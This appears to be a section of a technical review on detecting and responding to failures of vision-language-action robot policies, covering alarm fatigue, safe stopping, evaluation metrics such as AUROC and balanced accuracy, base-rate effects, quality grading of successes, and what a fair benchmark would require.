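How the robot responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Adding a fixed maneuver, in which the arm freezes, puts down anything it may be holding and backs away, raised the number of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures from 14 to 34 of 66. But it lowered the number for the weakened policies, in one case from 51 to 41 of 87. Responding to alarms with this maneuver instead of a full reset cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but the cost was still not clearly lower than that of doing nothing.

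### The person who answers

Suppose one person supervises ten robots that each make 30 attempts an hour and fail 4% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the supervisor gets about 29 false alarms an hour, one every two minutes, and at most 12 real ones. People who learn that most alarms are false tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. If the supervisor ignores half of the calls, h in the decision rule drops to 0.5 and the 5% threshold rises to 10%.

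*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports a user study in which people supervised a robot exploring an area. A learned rule produced fewer alerts than a fixed threshold and led to better performance. It triggered alerts mainly when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be able to help, so it accounted for h as well as p. Participants found it tiring to watch several panels at once and said the alerts reduced the need for constant monitoring. A study like this can't show whether people still respond after months of false alarms.

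Supervisors also differ. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), another exploration study, novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress. Such signs may come soon enough when a robot is stuck in a corridor, but they come too late when a glass is slipping out of a gripper. Novices may therefore benefit most from an early alarm.

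How much effort a person spends helping depends on what the robot asks for. The system by Yuan and colleagues treats answering a question about the instruction as low effort and correcting the robot by remote control as high effort. But a correction has a lasting benefit because it can serve as a new demonstration, much like those that SAVE requests for uncertain scenes.

### Stopping safely

While the robot waits for an answer, it has to be in a position where waiting is safe. An arm can usually hold a glass above a table for a minute, but it shouldn't hold a pan over a hot stove. If a humanoid robot loses power to its legs mid-step, it falls. The decision rule should therefore include the risk of stopping, which depends on when the robot stops.

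Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured the latest moment at which an emergency stop could still prevent a failure. Their robot arm carried a box at full speed on a flat tray, where only friction held it in place. For each movement that ended with the box falling, they replayed the movement and triggered the stop at different times, halving the search interval each time until they found the latest stop that kept the box on the tray.

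The detector tracks how the box moves relative to the tray. In 254 real movements, about 94% of its alarms were correct and it caught about 98% of the failures. An alarm counted only if it came before the last moment when it could still be useful. Versions of FAIL-Detect flagged nearly every movement, including the successful ones.

Shangguan and colleagues then used the estimate to slow the arm down instead of stopping it. The arm moves at full speed when the risk is 0 and slows steadily as the risk rises, reaching its minimum speed at 0.5, the last point at which stopping would still help. In one example without the speed control, the box fell 0.86 seconds into a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds. With it, the arm delivered the box in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

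This is a single demonstration on a task where slowing down is nearly always safe, and no VLA was in control. A VLA-controlled robot that pours, throws or walks may depend on its speed to succeed. For such tasks, a developer would have to find a safe way to interrupt each phase before letting any monitor slow or stop the robot.

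## How uncertainty estimates are tested

Developers can choose from dozens of published methods for monitoring a robot arm, but they can't easily rank them because the reported results use different metrics and tasks and can't be converted into one another. For example, Zollo and Zemel report an ECE of 0.05 for OpenVLA on one LIBERO suite, Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 on another, and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues report 79% accuracy on a third set of tasks.

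### Different tests for different questions

The studies differ in which policy they test, when they score and which measure they use. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), for instance, scores single steps, while most other studies score whole attempts.

| Study | Policy | Moment of scoring | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and Zemel | OpenVLA | Before the first movement | ECE and Brier score |
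| *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* | OpenVLA | Every step | AUROC and precision-recall area |
| Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | Flow-matching policies | During the attempt | Accuracy and warning time |
| Tang and colleagues | OpenVLA | After the attempt | AUROC and accuracy |
| Valle and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA | Average over the attempt | Correlation with graded quality |
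| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 | When the alarm sounds | Cost per completed task |

Test results can depend on when the signals are scored. In their paraphrase study, Li and colleagues recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO Spatial and calculated the AUROC of four signals in two ways.

| Signal | Whole attempt | First five predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.836 | 0.480 |
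| Disagreement between altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive action chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

The high values come largely from the length of the attempts, since simply counting the predictions gave an AUROC of 1.000.

The EgoOddball audit, by a different group of Li and colleagues, includes a formula for how well a timer could do without any camera. Let D be the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful attempts that have ended and the share of failed ones that have ended. Then

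highest balanced accuracy of a timer = (1 + D) / 2

If 90% of successful attempts but only 10% of failed ones have ended by step 100, an alarm that always sounds at that step has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, because it flags 90% of failures and only 10% of successes. The highest balanced accuracy that such a timer could reach was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of attempts that the audit examined. On all five FIPER tasks, it was higher than FIPER's own accuracy. A measure that gives less credit for late alarms mostly removed the timer's advantage.

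Studies also differ in how they define failure. LIBERO's simulator checks whether the objects end up in the right place. Karli and colleagues had an expert mark the steps where the robot needed help. For VLA-TUG, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* marks when each failure began and counts a warning as early only if it came before then.

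Even with a fixed definition of success, the outcome of an attempt is partly random. In the paraphrase study, two runs of OpenVLA-OFT from the same 500 starting positions had different outcomes for 20 of them (4%) because of small numerical differences on the graphics card. That is more than the 14 failures in the data used for the table.

### Too few failures

A policy that succeeds 97.8% of the time fails about 11 times in 500 rollouts, a common number for one LIBERO suite. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.75 on those 11 failures and 489 successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.92, so the monitor could be excellent or barely better than chance. With ten times as many rollouts, the interval narrows to between 0.70 and 0.80.

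*OGAM* reports that its attention monitor detected all 11 of π0.5's failures. A monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch 11 in a row about 4% of the time, so the true detection rate could be well below 100%. The detection rate for OpenVLA, 58 of 67 failures, is lower but much more precise because it is based on more failures.

Researchers can get more failures by making the task harder. In the paraphrase study, adding a distracting mug to the scene raised the number of failures from 14 to 51. Disagreement between rewordings then had an AUROC of 0.60 over the first five predictions, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.68. A threshold that caught 80% of the failures would also have flagged 68% of the successes.

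Failures that researchers provoke may differ from the ones an operator will see. A monitor that detects failures caused by an extra mug in the scene might miss a bottle slipping from the gripper. Provoking failures also makes alarms look more reliable, because it raises the share of attempts that fail.

### What rare failures do to alarms

Suppose a robot fails in 2% of attempts, and its monitor detects 90% of failures but also wrongly flags 10% of successes. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch 18 of the 20 failures and flag 98 of the 980 successes. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about one in six, would be correct.

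| Failures in 1,000 attempts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 150 | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The monitor has a balanced accuracy of 90% in all three rows. Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC depends on how common failures are, so an operator can't see the problem in the last row from either measure. The area under the precision-recall curve does change with the failure rate, but a random ranking scores about the share of attempts that fail. A value of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half of the attempts fail, but far better than chance if only 2% do.

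*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* reports an AUROC of 0.977 for its failure detector on 2,772 attempts by π0.5, of which 135 failed. At the strictest threshold, the detector flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes, or 108 true alarms and about 53 false ones. A lower threshold raised these rates to 96% and 6.1%, or about 130 true alarms and 161 false ones, so most alarms were false. The rates come from a sample of frames in each attempt, and a monitor that checks every frame has more chances to raise a false alarm.

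### Grading successful attempts

In a July 2025 study, since revised, Valle and colleagues tested how much a success rate leaves out. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA on four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator: picking up an object, moving one object near another, placing one inside another and placing one on top of another. They tested each model on 500 scenes per task, and 908 of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

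Two engineers watched every successful attempt and graded it as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. A low grade could mean that the robot had dropped the object several times or repeatedly hit other things. The two engineers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

SpatialVLA and π0 had fairly close success rates when picking up the object, with 191 and 161 successes, but 132 of SpatialVLA's successes were high quality, compared with 51 of π0's. When placing one object inside another, π0 succeeded 72 times and SpatialVLA 42 times, but they had almost the same number of high-quality successes, 25 and 24.

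The engineers also found 79 successes that should not have counted, for example because the object was already in the target position at the start. When OpenVLA had to place one object on another, the simulator recorded 19 successes, 13 of which were false.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, make a similar criticism of a benchmark for household chores. Its scores depend only on where the objects end up, so its success rates reveal little about safety and can exaggerate performance. If a robot knocks over two glasses while putting a plate in the right place, the attempt is still labeled a success. A monitor trained on such labels is not taught to raise an alarm in that case, and any alarm it did raise would count as false.

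### Thirteen measures

Valle and colleagues compared the grades with eight measures of uncertainty and five of quality. Four of the uncertainty measures are the token scores described earlier: top-token probability, margin, Gini score and entropy. Three others measure how unstable the robot's commands are. With a(t) for the command at step t, and averaging over all action dimensions, they are

position instability = average of |a(t) − a(t − 1)|

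velocity instability = average of |a(t) − 2a(t − 1) + a(t − 2)|

acceleration instability = average of |a(t) − 3a(t − 1) + 3a(t − 2) − a(t − 3)|

The table applies them to the last four commands in a single dimension.

| Commands, in mm | Position instability | Velocity instability | Acceleration instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
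| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three metrics respond strongly to a robot that keeps changing direction and give a perfect score to one that stands still. Their names are slightly misleading for OpenVLA because its commands are already changes in position, so its "position instability" is a change in velocity.

The last uncertainty measure, execution variability, is the spread of four predictions from the same image. Computing it added 1.1 to 2.9 seconds per prediction, and in six of the 12 combinations of model and task the four predictions were always identical. Valle and colleagues advise against using it. They had regarded it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of one policy's samples can't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

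Three of the quality measures calculate the same differences from the gripper's actual position. The fourth measures jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, over the whole path. The fifth checks whether the gripper keeps getting closer to the object and the target. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) points out that the measures need different information. A customer of a hosted model could calculate the instability of the model's commands, but the fifth measure requires the exact positions of the object and the target.

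The next table shows rank correlations between four of the measures and poor quality. A positive value means the measure tends to rise as quality falls. The table omits OpenVLA's two placing tasks because the model succeeded only nine times at one and six at the other.

| Task and model | Top-token score | Entropy | Velocity instability, commands | Velocity instability, gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
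| Pick up, OpenVLA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Pick up, π0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Pick up, SpatialVLA | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Move near, OpenVLA | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Move near, π0 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Move near, SpatialVLA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Put inside, π0 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Put inside, SpatialVLA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
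| Put on top, π0 | −0.66 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Put on top, SpatialVLA | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Valle and colleagues recommend velocity and acceleration instability as the most reliable uncertainty measures, and the gripper's velocity instability as the most consistent quality measure. No measure works everywhere, though, and they advise developers to check each one on their own model.

π0 generates its actions by flow matching, so Valle and colleagues calculated its token scores from the probabilities of five tokens from its language model. These scores warrant particular caution because the tokens don't encode the robot's movements, which may also explain why the correlation for the top-token score ranges from 0.60 to −0.66.

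The measures also failed to capture whether an object had turned over or changed direction. The engineers gave some successful attempts at the "move near" task low grades because of such changes, which could make an open bottle spill. When those attempts were excluded, the correlation for π0's entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.45. An operator concerned about spills would presumably want to include them.

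### Does jerky motion measure uncertainty?

The correlations between jerky motion and the grades are weaker evidence about uncertainty because the highest grade in all four tasks required smooth motion or a lack of hesitation. A measure of smoothness will correlate with such grades whether or not it reflects the model's uncertainty. The study therefore supports command instability as a measure of quality more than as a measure of uncertainty.

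Failed attempts are a better test, but velocity instability can be misleading on them. OpenVLA often failed by not moving at all, perhaps because it hadn't found the object. In the "move near" task, low-quality successes had higher velocity instability than failures in 73% of pairs, so an alarm for jerky commands would have tended to flag the successes instead of the failures. Valle and colleagues suggest checking that the robot moves at least a little. This check would catch an arm that stays still but not one that moves smoothly toward the wrong bottle.

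A robot may also need to move abruptly, for example to shake something loose. The instability values also depend on how often the policy sends commands, although this doesn't affect what the model has learned.

Jerky motion can be a useful sign of failure. In the SentryVLA tests, a measure of abrupt motion predicted failure on LIBERO Object as well as the action bound did. However, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could not show a benefit on their main test conditions from several monitors, including a similar measure, the average change between consecutive commands over 16 steps. A developer can use instability to detect trouble, but calling it uncertainty suggests that it would rise whenever the model faces a situation it can't handle.

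### Familiar tasks and real robots

Many studies, including the one by Tang and colleagues, choose their settings on the same tasks they later use for testing. This is a fair test for a robot that will keep doing those tasks, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would work on new ones.

Choosing settings on the same attempts used for testing can inflate the results. The EgoOddball audit repeated FIPER's evaluation but chose the settings on one half of the attempts and measured performance on the other. Accuracy hardly changed, but the score that rewards early alarms fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the rope-folding task. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* acknowledges a related problem because one of its false-alarm checks reuses the run that set the threshold.

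Thresholds can also fail to transfer between similar suites. In the paraphrase study, typical disagreement between rewordings was about twice as high on LIBERO Spatial as on LIBERO Object. When the threshold came from the wrong suite, 39% of predictions exceeded it instead of the intended 10%, and half of all attempts triggered an alarm.

Pooling results across tasks can hide how poorly a score predicts the outcome of individual attempts. On 500 LIBERO attempts released by the SAFE team, the EgoOddball audit predicted failure using only how often each task failed in other attempts. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for a token-probability score. A monitor should at least beat this baseline, and researchers should report results for each task separately.

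Valle and colleagues ran all their attempts in simulation and warn against applying the findings to physical robots without further tests. SAFE, for example, did much worse on new tasks with a real arm than in simulation. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) provides a low-cost setup for real-robot tests that other laboratories can reproduce. Nine policies each attempted 90 scenes three times, or 2,430 trials in all. The benchmark records only success or failure, but the repeated attempts would suit a calibration test. If a policy's confidence is 95% in scenes where it succeeds once in three attempts, that confidence is too high.

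### No shared benchmark yet

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a benchmark specifically for uncertainty in VLAs, but several related benchmarks cover part of the problem.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real, and tests whether 13 vision-language models can tell from a recording if a finished attempt succeeded. The best model had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. If an uncertainty study used such a model to label attempts, the labels would often be wrong. FailBench doesn't test whether a VLA's own confidence is right, and 54% of its attempts are failures, far more than a good robot would produce.

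*VLM-UQBench* (2026) measures uncertainty about an image separately from uncertainty about the text, but it covers vision-language models that answer questions and includes no robot actions. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic tests the reasoning model that directs a VLA.

The most promising starting point for an uncertainty benchmark may be *FailPoint-X* (2026), a set of 629 natural failures by one policy. Each failure includes a marked interval in which things went wrong and simulator states from which researchers can restart the attempt. The dataset is meant to improve policies through human corrections, and it would need matching successes and recorded confidence scores to test uncertainty estimates. It also relies on one annotator, with a coordinator making the final decisions.

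### What an adequate test would require

A fair comparison would have every monitor score the same fixed set of recorded attempts by one or more public policies. The recordings would include the token probabilities or internal features that each monitor needs. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that researchers also report extra cameras, privileged simulator information and additional model calls, since these are among the resources a method uses. It proposes measuring calibration over different time spans, and the error rate on the cases a system accepts when it may decline a fixed share.

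The final test should use tasks and surroundings that were not used to train the monitor or set its threshold. It should also compare the monitor with a timer and with a prediction based on each task's past failure rate, because a complicated monitor that does no better than these is not worth installing.

The test also needs enough failures to measure the detection rate precisely. Measuring a rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 failures, or about 3,000 attempts if the robot fails 2% of the time. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 250 failures, or about 12,000 attempts. Researchers can provoke extra failures if they report them separately from the natural ones. An operator can combine the detection and false-alarm rates with the failure rate at their own site to estimate how many alarms will be correct.

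False-alarm rates should be measured per attempt, not per step. Warning time should be measured from the alarm to the last moment when a response could still help, as in the tests by Shangguan and colleagues with a box on a tray.

Good detection scores don't guarantee that acting on a monitor's alarms will help. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitors were acceptable by the usual detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed a benefit over never intervening. A safety test would also have to count collisions, spills and broken objects.

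A simulator can replay the same attempt with and without an uncertainty monitor's intervention. On a real arm, researchers would have to turn on the monitor's responses for a random half of the attempts and compare the damage. If the robot normally breaks something in 2% of attempts and the monitor halves that rate, they would need about 2,300 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per attempt, testing one monitor on one robot would take more than 150 hours of supervised work.
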